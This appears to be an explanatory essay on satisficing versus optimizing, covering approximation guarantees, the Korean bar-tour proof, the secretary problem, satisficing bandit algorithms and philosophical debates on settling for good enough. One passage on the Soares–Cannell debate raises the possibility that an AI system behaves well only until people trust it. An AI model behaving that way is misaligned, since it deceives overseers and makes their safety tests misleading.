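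A household may be unable to tell whether it is spending its money in the best possible way, but it can easily tell whether it would prefer a neighbor's spending to its own. Gilboa and colleagues therefore expect households to copy one another even when they have no doubts about quality and no wish to fit in. They also expect people to divide their income into budgets for housing, food and so on, then choose within each budget. This makes each choice manageable but can rule out trades between categories, such as John giving up coffee to buy a car.

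### Guarantees short of the best

When exact search takes too long, the courier may still be able to guarantee a fraction of the highest possible fee. A natural shortcut is to load parcels in order of fee per kilogram, skipping any that don't fit. This can go badly wrong, as it does here with a van that carries 100 kg:

| Parcel | Weight | Fee | Fee per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 1 kg | $2 | $2 |
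| Crate | 100 kg | $100 | $1 |

The courier loads the envelope first, which leaves no room for the crate, and earns 2% of what was possible. With a bigger van and crate, the percentage would be lower.

The courier can fix this by also considering a load of only the most valuable parcel that fits in the van, and choosing whichever of the two loads earns more. This always earns at least half of the maximum. Suppose the courier discards any parcel too heavy for the van, then loads the rest from highest to lowest fee per kilogram until one doesn't fit. If the courier could fill the remaining capacity with part of that parcel, the load would earn at least as much as any load of whole parcels, because it would use the kilograms with the highest fees. The maximum is therefore no more than the fees for the parcels already loaded plus the full fee for the one that didn't fit. At least one of those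 two amounts must be half the maximum or more, and the courier's final choice earns at least as much as either.

The corrected method can still lose nearly half of the possible earnings. If the van could take two 50 kg parcels at $50 each or one 51 kg parcel at $52, the method would choose the single parcel, and the van would earn $52 instead of $100.

More computation can improve the guarantee. For 60 parcels, the courier can round each fee down to a multiple of one six-thousandth of the highest fee, then use dynamic programming to find the lightest load for each rounded total. Rounding lowers a load's total fee by at most 60/6,000, or 1%, of the highest fee, and the best load earns at least that fee, so the result is within 1% of the best. The table has at most 21.6 million entries, however precise the weights are. Finding a load within 1% of the maximum is easy, even though deciding whether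 any load reaches a particular total may be hard.

For some problems, guaranteeing half of the maximum utility is as hard as finding the best option. If a shopper gets a utility of 1 for a bundle with every feature and 0 for anything else, a method with that guarantee must find a complete bundle whenever one exists.

Guarantees can also conflict with the usual idea of rationality. Camara shows that fast methods can guarantee at least half of the best expected payoff for many objectives that are hard to maximize. But under a standard assumption about computation, an agent that uses a fast method with this guarantee cannot be maximizing the expected value of any utility function. The agent may therefore serve its real objective better by making choices that look inconsistent.

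### A walk to 81,998 bars

Heuristic searches lack even these guarantees, but they can still find the best option. One example comes from another NP-hard problem, the traveling salesman problem, that of finding the shortest round trip through every place on a list. University of Waterloo's *korea81998* describes a walk to 81,998 bars in South Korea, the largest such problem on a road map that anyone had solved exactly. The researchers started with a police list of 90,680 bars and kept only one at each location, as University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Data* explains. Mapping software then estimated the walking times between all 3.36 billion pairs. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

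According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, William Cook's team sent the data on December 10, 2024 to Keld Helsgaun, creator of the heuristic search program LKH. An hour later he had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds. The next day he combined 47 LKH tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days. By December 14, three independent runs had reached the same length. The first tour was only 0.09% longer than this, a difference of less than four hours.

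Proving that the second tour was the best took about two more months. The proof relies on a lower bound, a time that no tour can beat. To get one, the researchers let a program called Concorde use fractions of links between bars, such as half of one link and half of another. The fractions at each bar must add up to two, for one arrival and one departure. Another rule prevents separate loops, such as one around Seoul and one around Busan, by requiring the fractions of the links leaving any group of bars to add up to at least two. Every real tour obeys these rules, so the shortest fractional solution can't be longer than the shortest tour. The researchers then added more rules that all real tours obey, which raised the bound.

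The University of Waterloo's *konbini40426 Computation* shows how this works for a tour of 40,426 Japanese convenience stores. The best known tour took 35,578,434 seconds and the lower bound was 35,574,287, leaving a gap of 4,147 seconds. In the fractional solution, the links leaving one group of stores added up to 2.8. A real tour crosses the edge of a group an even number of times, so the Concorde solver split the tours into those with at most two crossings and those with at least four. The lower bounds for these cases were 35,577,076 and 35,576,908 seconds. Every tour belongs to one of the two cases, so the smaller number became the new bound for all tours. This cut the gap to 1,526 seconds, and further splits eventually closed it.

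For the Korean tour, the search split the problem into 2,121 subproblems and used 10.2 years of processor time. The whole computation took roughly 44 processor-years and ran on many processors over three months. The Japanese tour had half as many stops but needed 113,651 subproblems and about 43 processor-years. The researchers had changed their methods for Korea, but they could not run enough trials to tell whether the changes had helped or they had just been lucky.

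Helsgaun's tour also reduced the computation needed for the proof. Concorde could discard a whole group of tours once it had shown that all of them would take longer than his.

### Finding the best and knowing it

Helsgaun had found the best tour by December 11, but nobody could be sure of that until the proof was complete. Even with much smaller problems, it is hard for people to know when to stop without a proof or a good bound. In an experiment in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, participants had five minutes to choose the best load from 10 to 12 items, and almost never used all their time. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) found in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* that only a minority of their participants solved such problems. Those who did often succeeded quickly but seemed not to realize it. Participants also kept working well past the point where more effort helped.

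For someone who only wants to make the walk, a proof is useful only if the search for it might turn up a better tour. The lower bound limits how much better that tour could be. In the Japanese case, the gap was 4,147 seconds, or about 0.012% of the total. A firm with a similar percentage gap that spent $10 million a year on its routes could save at most about $1,200 a year by closing it. At 5 cents per processor-hour, 43 processor-years would cost nearly $19,000. If the gap were 5%, the firm could save up to $500,000 a year and should keep looking, though more heuristic search might still be a better use of its money than a proof.

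Small errors in the estimated walking times could also easily change which tour is fastest in reality. The first Korean tour was longer than the best by an average of 0.17 seconds per leg, and a typical leg takes about three minutes.

A proof is more useful when many people will use the answer, or when a decision depends on whether something is impossible. If a firm wants to know whether one driver can visit every customer in a single shift, a failed heuristic search doesn't settle the question. A lower bound on the route time that is longer than the shift shows that the firm needs a second driver, even if nobody has found the best route. Researchers also use proofs to test heuristics. Helsgaun's method found the best tour in both the Korean and Japanese problems, which is good evidence that it works on similar maps but little evidence that it works on other kinds of problem.

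### Specifications no computer can carry out

The minimax rule for chess defines the best move through a search that no computer could finish. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine would do it. The machine would list every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backward to find which moves lead to a win. Assuming about 30 legal moves per turn and 40 moves by each player, Shannon estimated that there are 10^120 possible games. He wrote that a machine checking a million games a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10^106 years.

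A machine can play some games perfectly without searching ahead. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a simple calculation on the pile sizes shows who can force a win. Shannon knew of no such formula for chess and doubted that there was one. He aimed instead for "tolerably good" play, using a rough score that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, and adjusts for things like weak pawns. The machine looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and applies the minimax rule to those estimates instead of to final results.

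In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares argued that if we can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we are probably missing basic concepts and aren't ready to write a practical program. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. Shannon's procedure, though impractical, showed how a machine could do it. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years after Shannon's paper and used the idea of a tree of possible moves without searching the whole tree.

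Soares contrasted chess with the task of making as much diamond as possible, given a computer the size of Jupiter. AIXI doesn't solve the diamond task, because it maximizes a reward it receives from outside and treats each possible environment as a black box. A diamond maker would have to find carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep track of them if it later learned that atoms have parts. Soares argued that nobody knew how to write such a program for a computer of any size.

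In the comments on the MIRI essay, Jacob Cannell objected that this approach reflects an old-fashioned interest in exact solutions. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment. He also thought that imagining unlimited computing power could mislead researchers. Someone asked to simulate an infinite universe might try to compute all of it, when the practical answer is to compute only the parts somebody will look at.

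Soares replied that he would accept a statistical solution and wasn't asking for an exact one. He pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied on many handwritten rules. Judea Pearl and others later replaced many of those rules with a general way to reason with probabilities, even though the systems' designers could have claimed that the world was too messy for theory. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had taken over in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were replacing expert systems almost everywhere, with Go as an exception. Within a year AlphaGo, which used neural networks, had beaten one of the world's best Go players. But it also searched a tree of possible moves, as in Shannon's approach.

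The history of chess shows that an impractical specification can help, but it can't show that one is necessary. Chess is also a favorable case, because its rules already define winning. Neural networks show that designers can build very capable systems without knowing how to calculate the best answer. But designers usually still need a score to train the network on, and Soares had already classed deep learning as a method for problems we know how to solve by brute force. So its success doesn't show how to write the diamond program, where the difficulty is defining the score in terms of things in the world.

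The two men also wanted different kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Soares wanted to understand why a search would produce only satisfactory results before anyone ran it on a powerful system. Cannell proposed testing groups of weaker systems and building on the safest ones. Another commenter objected that a system might behave well only until people trusted it, in which case good test results would be misleading.

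## Search rules that aim at good enough

When the best option takes too much effort to find, an agent needs a rule for when to stop looking. The rule depends on what the agent counts as good enough, and similar-sounding targets can require very different searches.

### Simon's rule and the sale of a house

A satisficing agent examines options in turn and takes the first that meets its aspiration level. In Simon's full rule, the agent also lowers the level if acceptable options prove hard to find, and raises it for the next choice if they prove easy to find. Simon called this a "vague principle" and did not say how fast the level should move. Lowering the level means some option will eventually meet it. Raising it leaves fewer acceptable options, which brings the agent closer to the best one over a series of choices. An agent that finds nothing acceptable can also look for options it had not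 considered. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. Many tried to invent a safer option instead of choosing one of those given.

A yes-or-no test also reduces how much the agent has to find out. Simon tried this on two chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won game instead of scoring every possible result. A full search eight moves ahead for each player would have covered about 10^24 lines of play, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

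Simon's main example is someone selling a house who considers any price above $15,000 satisfactory. He points out that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next. The seller may therefore accept $16,000, even though $25,000 would be better, because nobody has offered $25,000.

Such a seller can calculate the best acceptance price for each day. Simon showed that it equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offers and acting optimally from then on. Suppose the seller has five days, receives one offer a day, and must accept the last. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000. The day 5 offer will average $15,000, so on day 4 the seller should accept anything higher. The day 4 offer has a 50% chance of being higher, and if it is, it will average $17,500. A seller who reaches day 4 can therefore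 expect an average of $16,250, which is the acceptance price for day 3. Working backward gives $16,953 for day 2 and $17,417 for day 1.

This calculation requires the probability of every offer on every future day. Simon thought that a seller without this information would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. The table compares the calculated prices with three simpler rules, both when offers are as expected and when they are $3,000 lower.

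| Rule | Acceptance prices, days 1 to 4 | Average sale, offers as expected | Average sale, offers $3,000 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated prices | $17,417, $16,953, $16,250, $15,000 | $17,751 | $13,105 |
| Fixed price | $17,000 every day | $17,660 | $12,000 |
| Falling price | $19,000, $17,000, $15,000, $13,000 | $17,513 | $13,760 |
| First offer | Any | $15,000 | $12,000 |

The calculated prices do best when the seller is right about the market, though the fixed price earns only $91 less. When the seller is wrong, the falling price does best because it soon reaches a level that buyers will pay. But a seller who started at $19,000 and came down by only $1,000 a day would average $12,450 in the weaker market, less than with the calculated prices.

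In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) concluded from more than 60 years of research that satisficing is typically worse than optimizing when the agent knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective when it does not.

### Choosing one candidate from a sequence

The seller could judge each offer against a known range of prices. In the secretary problem, an employer can only compare candidates with one another. The standard version makes these assumptions:

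- The employer knows how many candidates there are and could rank them all without ties.
- The candidates arrive one at a time, and every order is equally likely.
- The employer must accept or reject each candidate before seeing the next, and cannot go back.
- The employer must hire someone, so will have to take the last candidate after rejecting all the others.

The rule that gives the employer the highest chance of hiring the single best candidate is to pass over about the first 37%, then take the first candidate who is better than everyone so far.

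We can see where the 37% comes from by letting `x` be the fraction that the employer passes over. If the best candidate is in that group, the employer has lost them. If the best candidate arrives later, at a fraction `t` of the way through the sequence, the employer hires them only if nobody between `x` and `t` was good enough to end the search. This happens when the best of the earlier candidates was in the group passed over, which has probability `x/t`. Averaging over all the places where the best candidate might be gives:

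```
P(hiring the best) = x × ln(1/x)
```

The formula applies when there are many candidates. Its value is highest when `x` is `1/e`, about 0.37, and the chance of success is then also `1/e`. Passing over only 10% would succeed 23% of the time, because the employer would have too few early candidates to compare later ones with. Passing over 60% would succeed 31% of the time, because the best candidate would often be among those rejected.

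The rule can fail badly when the best candidate is in the first 37%. Nobody later can beat them, so the employer rejects everyone until only the last candidate remains. That person is no better than a random choice, so with `n` candidates their average rank is about `n`/2, where rank 1 is the best. These failures alone add about 0.37 × `n`/2, or 0.18`n`, to the expected rank of the person hired. The expected rank is about 20 with 100 candidates and about 184,000 with a million.

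An employer who wants a good candidate, and does not insist on the best, should try to minimize the expected rank instead. Chow, Moriguti and Robbins (1964), in *Optimal selection based on relative rank (the "secretary problem")*, studied the rule that does this. Bruss (2005), in *What Is Known About Robbins' Problem?*, gives the value that its expected rank approaches as the number of candidates grows:

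```
(1 + 2/1)^(1/2) × (1 + 2/2)^(1/3) × (1 + 2/3)^(1/4) × ...  =  3.87 (approximately)
```

The rule passes over about the first 26% of the candidates and then gradually lowers its standard. An employer who uses it to choose from a million candidates can expect a rank below 4, where 1 is the best. Krieger and Samuel-Cahn (2009) call this result astonishing in *The Secretary Problem of Minimizing the Expected Rank*.

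| | Maximizing the chance of the best | Minimizing expected rank |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates passed over | First 37% | First 26% |
| Who is acceptable after that | Only the best so far | The best so far until 45% of candidates have arrived, either of the top two until 56%, then the top three, and so on |
| Chance of hiring the best | 37% | About 25% |
| Expected rank among 100 | About 20 | Below 4 |
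| Expected rank among a million | About 184,000 | Below 4 |

The employer accepts a drop of about 12 percentage points in the chance of hiring the best candidate in exchange for almost eliminating the risk of ending up with a random one. The standard falls like Simon's aspiration level, but here the assumptions determine exactly when it should fall.

The exact cut-offs are hard to calculate when there are many candidates, so Krieger and Samuel-Cahn propose a simpler rule. The employer accepts candidate number `i` if that candidate's rank among those seen so far is at most `2.4 × i / (n + 1 − i)`. With 100 candidates, the employer accepts the best so far from the 30th onward, the second best from the 46th and the third best from the 57th. For large numbers of candidates, the expected rank is 3.93, only slightly worse than the optimum. If the employer can tolerate up to a 5% chance of hiring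 nobody, a version of the rule lowers the expected rank of those hired to 2.99.

The chance of hiring the best candidate also rises, from 37% to 58% according to Bruss, if the employer can score each candidate and knows how scores are distributed in the population. The statistician Herbert Robbins told a conference in 1990 that he would like to see the expected-rank version of this problem solved before he died, but nobody had found the optimal rule when Bruss wrote.

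A good rule was easier to find. The employer accepts candidate number `k` if their score is in the top `2/(n − k + 2)` of the population. With 100 candidates, the first must be in the top 2%, the 50th in the top 4% and the 90th in the top 17%. The expected rank is at most 2.33 for any number of candidates. Bruss also reports that no rule can get below about 1.9 when there are many candidates. The employer can therefore be sure of being close to the optimum without knowing the optimal rule.

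### Sampling for the top 1%

If the agent can return to options it has already examined, it can draw some at random and keep the best. In the 1990s, the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho and his colleagues used this idea in a method they called ordinal optimization. The method was for systems such as factories and networks that engineers can evaluate only by slow simulation. They proposed looking for an option in a top fraction of the set instead of the single best one.

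The chance that `N` random draws include at least one option from the top fraction `a` is:

```
1 − (1 − a)^N
```

Each draw misses the top 1% with probability 0.99, so 459 draws all miss it with probability 0.99^459, or just under 1%. An agent that makes 459 draws therefore has a 99% chance of finding an option in the top 1%. It needs 44 draws for the same chance of finding one in the top 10%, and 4,603 for the top 0.1%.

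The formula does not depend on the size of the set. The courier with 60 parcels had 2^60 possible loads, and 459 random ones would very probably include at least one from the top 1%. The chance that they would include the single best load is about 1 in 2.5 million billion. To have a 99% chance of finding that load by sampling without repeats, the courier would have to examine 99% of the set.

The agent also has to recognize which of its samples is best. This is easy if the scores are exact, but a simulation gives a different score each time. The other main idea in ordinal optimization is that ranking options takes fewer simulations than measuring their values accurately. Suppose two factory layouts differ by 1 point on average, and each layout's results have a standard deviation of 5 points.

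| Simulations of each layout | Typical error in each layout's average | Chance of picking the worse layout |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 points | 8% |
| 400 | 0.25 points | 0.2% |

Four times as many simulations halve the error in each average but make a wrong choice more than 30 times less likely.

An option in the top 1% can still be poor. Suppose one code out of 10,000 opens a safe. Of the 100 codes in the top 1%, 99 do not work, and 459 random attempts have less than a 5% chance of opening the safe. The walk to 81,998 Korean bars has a similar problem. Random tours go back and forth across the country, and each adds up so many legs that nearly all of them have about the same length. Even one from the top 1% would be many times longer than the tour that Helsgaun's program found in an hour. Random sampling works well when good options are fairly common, but to find rare ones, the agent has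 to use the structure of the problem.

### Repeated choices with unknown rewards

So far the agent has made one choice and then stopped. Reverdy and colleagues studied an agent that chooses repeatedly and learns how good its options are while using them, like a courier who picks a route every day. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

Suppose three routes get the courier there on time on 30%, 60% and 90% of days, and the courier wants to be on time at least half the time. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, use two measures of loss:

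```
standard regret    = sum of (r* − r(t))
satisficing regret = sum of max(S − r(t), 0)
```

Here `r(t)` is the true average reward of the option chosen on day `t`, `r*` is the highest average of any option, and `S` is the threshold. Both sums run over all days so far.

| Ten days on one route | Standard regret | Satisficing regret |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on time | 6 | 2 |
| 60% on time | 3 | 0 |
| 90% on time | 0 | 0 |

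In the second measure, good days cannot make up for bad ones, so ten days on the best route do not cancel the regret of 2 from ten days on the worst. The measure suits a firm that has promised a level of service, such as answering 99% of requests in time, and gains nothing by exceeding it.

Standard bandit algorithms are designed to keep standard regret low. Upper confidence bound (UCB) adds a margin to each option's average result, larger for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Under both, standard regret grows with the logarithm of time, which is close to the best possible rate. It rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of days is multiplied by ten. But their *satisficing* regret also keeps growing, because they never entirely stop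 testing the poor routes.

The courier could test the routes for a while and then use one forever, but the test might lead to the wrong choice. If there were a 1% chance of settling on the 30% route, the expected satisficing regret would rise by 0.002 every day without limit.

### How SELECT works

Feng and colleagues designed an algorithm called SELECT that keeps checking the option it has settled on. It works in rounds, each with three steps:

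1. Run an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as UCB, for a set number of trials. Pick one of these trials at random and make the option used in it the candidate. A good bandit algorithm uses good options more and more often, so longer runs tend to produce better candidates.
2. Try the candidate a set number of times, whatever the results.
3. Calculate a cautious estimate of the candidate's average, called the lower confidence bound. Keep using the candidate as long as this estimate is at least `S`, and update it after each trial. If the estimate falls below `S`, start a new and longer round.

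After `m` trials of the candidate in the second and third steps, the cautious estimate is the average result minus `√(4 ln(m) / m)`. When SELECT uses UCB or Thompson sampling in the first step, each round is four times as long as the one before. The table shows what the estimate would be at the start of the third step if the results matched the true averages.

| Round | Trials in step 1 | Trials in step 2 | Amount subtracted | Estimate for the 60% route | Estimate for the 90% route |
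|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.18 | Below 0 | Below 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 0.83 | Below 0 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the best route first passes in round 4 and the 60% route in round 6, although both are satisfactory. The caution makes early rounds fail even when the candidate is good, but it lets SELECT drop a bad candidate quickly. Once the third step begins, a candidate below the threshold lasts about one more trial on average.

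Earlier algorithms dropped an option only after its average, or an optimistic estimate of it, fell below the threshold. This is slow when an option narrowly misses the threshold. Detecting a shortfall of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 trials, for a total regret of about 100, and detecting a shortfall of 0.001 takes about a million trials, for a regret of about 1,000. When the options lie on a continuous scale, such as prices, some can miss by arbitrarily small amounts, so the earlier methods can no longer guarantee a fixed limit on regret.

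SELECT can guarantee a fixed limit on total satisficing regret, however long the agent continues, if the best option is better than the threshold. Each round adds roughly twice as much regret as the one before. But once the rounds are long enough for the cautious estimate to separate the best option from the threshold, each has at most a one in four chance of leading to another. If the first of these long rounds adds 1 unit of regret, the next adds at most 2 × 1/4 on average, the one after that 4 × 1/16, and so on, for a total of at most 2 units.

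Feng and colleagues prove that, with `K` options, SELECT's expected satisficing regret is at most about `K/(r* − S)`, where `r*` is the best average and `S` is the threshold, apart from logarithmic factors that do not depend on time. Raising the threshold to halve this gap therefore roughly doubles the bound. They also prove that every algorithm has regret about this large on some problems, so SELECT's bound is close to the best possible. If the threshold equals the best average, this bound no longer applies, and the guarantee allows regret to grow with the square root of time.

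SELECT has a similar fallback when no option meets the threshold. Its standard regret is then at most about `√(K × T)` after `T` trials, again apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per trial still shrinks toward zero, but the total can grow much faster than a logarithm. Going from 10,000 trials to a million multiplies the square root by 10 and the logarithm by only 1.5. SAT-UCB, an earlier algorithm for finite sets, keeps the growth of regret logarithmic in this case. A user who suspects that no option meets the threshold may therefore prefer SAT-UCB's guarantee.

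These guarantees concern averages, which can hide rare but very large losses. SELECT can suffer such losses because its rounds lengthen so quickly. Feng and colleagues also offer SELECT-LITE, a version that lengthens its rounds more gradually and uses a stricter test. It makes large losses much rarer while still keeping expected satisficing regret constant over time. For standard regret, by contrast, earlier work showed that an algorithm with the same protection against large losses cannot keep the growth of its expected regret logarithmic.

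### Results on simulated problems and avocado prices

In their first test, Feng and colleagues ran a variant of SELECT on four options with average rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7. The variant can reject a candidate before the second step ends and reuses results from earlier rounds. Averaged over 5,000 runs, its satisficing regret barely rose after 2,500 trials, while Thompson sampling's kept growing. The variant had the lowest regret of all the methods when its first step used Thompson sampling. When that step used UCB, the variant did about as well as SAT-UCB and slightly worse than SAT-UCB+, a related heuristic with no guarantee.

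They tested the fallback by setting the threshold at 1.5, far above what any option could reach. The variant's standard regret was then similar to that of Thompson sampling when its first step used Thompson sampling, and higher when its first step used UCB. Both versions did better than SAT-UCB, even though SAT-UCB has a stronger guarantee. A threshold of 0.85 would probably have been a harder test, because the variant would have needed more trials to reject each candidate.

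In two problems with a continuous range of options, SELECT's satisficing regret leveled off after about 500 trials, while that of the other methods tested did not level off.

The pricing test modeled demand from 52 weeks of organic avocado sales in New York in 2015. In the model, average weekly sales are 32,724 minus 7,678 times the price in dollars. The algorithms chose prices between $0 and $4 and received noisy revenue figures. Feng and colleagues set the threshold at 8.0 on a scale where the highest possible average revenue works out to about 8.5. SELECT's satisficing regret stopped growing after about 3,000 trials, while the other three methods' regret kept growing. With a threshold of 10, which no price could reach, SELECT had slightly lower standard regret than LinUCB, the algorithm it used in its first step.

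This is good evidence that SELECT works as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that a shop should use it. In the model, any price from about $1.61 to $2.65 meets the threshold. The average weekly prices in the data ranged from $1.65 to $2.34, so the sellers were already charging satisfactory prices every week. A shop that changed its price once a week would also need nearly 58 years to complete 3,000 trials.

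### What each kind of regret leaves out

SELECT's constant regret can't be compared directly with UCB's logarithmic regret, because the two measure different losses. Suppose two routes are on time on 85% and 90% of days, and the threshold is still 50%. Both pass SELECT's test easily, so the courier may settle on the 85% route and never leave it. If so, the satisficing regret stops growing, but the standard regret rises by 0.05 a day, which is much faster than logarithmic growth, and reaches 50 after 1,000 days and 5,000 after 100,000.

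Whether this matters depends on what the courier wants. If customers care only that at least half of the deliveries are on time, the courier has lost nothing. If the courier earns a bonus for each punctual delivery, missing the better route means losing bonuses, which satisficing regret does not count. Simon's courier would raise the aspiration level after such an easy success, perhaps to 88%, and would then have a reason to look for the better route. SELECT keeps its starting threshold, so the courier would have to decide when to raise it.

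## Whether it is rational to settle for less than the best

The courier who settles on the 85% route may never learn that another route is better. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent who does know of a better option, one that is available and free to take, can rationally reject it just because another is good enough.

### What both sides accept

Almost everyone agrees that a search should stop when the drawbacks of searching further would outweigh the benefits. Suppose a buyer has found a house that scores 80. Another week of looking has a 20% chance of turning up one that scores 90, but the time and trouble would be equivalent to losing 3 points. The expected gain is only 2 points, so the buyer should stop.

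Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, points out that this is still optimizing. A satisficing buyer might stop at the same house, but only because 80 is good enough, and would not need to know the 20% figure.

The disputed case involves no search costs or ignorance. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, calls a situation "transparent" if the agent knows every option and how the options rank. *We Are Optimizers* describes one in which a seller named Moe has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the last. The offers arrive with no delay between them and stay open, and Moe cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is $100,000, the fourth is $172,800 and the fifth is $207,360. The question is whether Moe can rationally take the fourth.

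### Slote's seller and Pettit's reply

The philosopher Michael Slote defended this kind of choice. In his best-known example, someone who is moving wants a good price for his house but not necessarily the highest. He accepts a suitable offer at once, although waiting a few days for a better one would carry no cost or risk. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Slote says the seller need not be anxious about losing the buyer and may just be "moderate or modest in what he wants or needs". Slote also describes a woman who wants to be a fine lawyer like her mother but has no wish to be the best lawyer she could be.

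In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) finds satisficing with a fixed threshold very attractive if the value at stake is subjective, such as happiness. He adds that a rule can be plausible for one kind of value and not for another. For example, we can understand someone who wants society to maximize the excellence of its most excellent members, even if we disagree, but nobody wants it to maximize the happiness of its happiest members. So an example about a person who has had a good lunch and doesn't want a snack may show more about pleasure than about choice in general.

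Pettit and Slote (1984), in *Satisficing consequentialism*, took opposite sides. Pettit accepted that there can be good reasons for a policy of satisficing, but held that the policy is irrational without them. Schmidtz credits him with the main objection, that whatever makes an option better is also a reason to choose it. Suppose a seller has simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000 and prefers the larger. The seller can't defend taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too.

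Slote replies that a rational person doesn't need a reason for every choice. Someone getting dressed may grab one of several similar blouses without being able to say why. Schmidtz agrees that it can be rational to leave a choice to impulse, especially if the person is late for a train. But this doesn't make it rational to compare two blouses, see that one is clearly better and deliberately take the other.

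Schmidtz also doubts that we can trust our reaction to the house example. In real markets, a seller who turns down a good offer may never get another, and our intuitions about house sales reflect that risk even when we are told to ignore it. Putting the two offers side by side removes the risk, and I think the example then loses most of its appeal.

### Settling in one part of a life

Schmidtz's own defense of satisficing starts from the fact that people have many goals. He uses "local optimizing" to mean trying to make one part of life, such as housing, go as well as possible, and "global optimizing" to mean trying to do the same for life as a whole. The two can conflict, because time spent looking for a better house is time away from work, friends and children.

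A house buyer can limit the search by setting a deadline, a threshold for what counts as satisfactory, or both. A buyer with a four-week deadline and no threshold would keep looking for all four weeks. A buyer who also has a threshold and finds a satisfactory house in the first week can spend the other three weeks on other things. Schmidtz suspects that thresholds work best when people know exactly what they want. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to take the first one that had at least 85% of them. Rosenberg bought the first house he saw, which scored 85%.

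Settling also matters after the search, because some rewards of a job or a marriage come only to people who have stopped looking for a better one. Similarly, someone who moved to a better house every month would keep paying moving costs without staying long enough to enjoy any of the houses.

*What Makes a Good Decision* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) cites research in which people who tend to satisfice were happier and more satisfied with their decisions than people who tend to maximize. This fits Schmidtz's view, but the reason may be that contented people find it easier to settle.

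Schmidtz holds that satisficing is only ever a means to something else, because giving up the chance of a better result requires a reason. He admits that there may be no best life, as when someone must choose between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs them. In that case, a threshold can't be justified as a step toward the best life, though it can still leave room for several goals. None of this helps Moe, who would give up nothing by taking the fifth offer.

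### Two ways to choose less

Tucker argues that the two sides have partly been talking about different things. In what he calls motivated submaximization, people want as much of a good as they can get but take less because of a *countervailing consideration*, a separate reason against taking more. In what he calls radical satisficing, people take less because they only wanted enough, and not as a means to anything else.

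The same sale could be an example of either, depending on the seller's reasons.

| Why the seller takes $200,000 instead of $210,000 | Kind of choice |
|---|---|
| The seller promised the house to the lower bidder | Countervailing consideration |
| The lower bidder is the seller's sister | Countervailing consideration |
| The seller has found that haggling less makes life happier overall | A means to a greater good |
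| The seller wants at least $200,000 and doesn't care about getting more | Radical satisficing |

Pettit's objection does not apply to the first two sellers, because the promise and the family tie favor only the lower offer. The third seller follows Schmidtz's advice. Only the fourth makes the choice that Pettit considers irrational.

Slote's example does not make clear which kind of seller he had in mind. Tucker concludes that such examples show, at most, that one of the two kinds of choice can be appropriate. He even reads Slote as defending the first kind, because Slote's moderate person has a standing reason to take more, and not needing more is a reason against taking it.

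Tucker still thinks the fourth seller can be defended. Pettit's objection shows that the extra $10,000 is a reason to take the higher offer. But to show that refusing it is irrational, a critic must also assume that an agent has to act on such a reason unless something opposes it. Tucker replies that some reasons may *justify* a choice without *requiring* it. He proposes that people who are not yet well off must take an improvement unless something counts against it, while people who are already well off may decline it. So a seller who would struggle on $200,000 must take the higher offer, but one who would flourish on either may take the lower.

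This answers the charge that satisficers contradict themselves, since a seller whose final aim is to get at least $200,000 achieves it with either offer. But it has odd results. If a person counts as well off at 100 points of well-being, someone choosing between 99 and 100 must take the extra point, while someone choosing between 100 and 1,000 may turn down the extra 900. Tucker does not claim to have shown the proposal is true. He regards the debate as a stalemate, with no good argument yet on either side.

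Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* gives a reason to doubt such a broad permission. If two tubs of ice cream cost the same and are equally fattening, it is hard to see why anyone should choose the worse one because it is good enough. But if a shopper has already bought the worse one when the better one arrives, it seems fine not to go back and exchange it. The trouble of making the exchange can explain why the two cases seem different, but a permission to take anything good enough can't, because it covers both equally.

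### Shoes, singing and a marathon

Tenenbaum describes buying a pair of shoes in the second shop he visits. A friend points out that Toronto has dozens more shoe shops, and that one of them very probably has a nicer pair for less. Tenenbaum replies that these shoes are good enough and keeps them. This seems perfectly rational, but he grants that a maximizer can explain it. More shopping would mean missing coffee with a friend and dealing with more sales clerks, so stopping may be the best choice overall.

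His own defense of satisficing relies on goals that take a long time and have no exact definition. Suppose Mary wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. At any given moment she would rather sing, and one more second of singing won't affect her training. But if she reasons this way every time, she will never be ready for the race, which she cares about more than any amount of singing.

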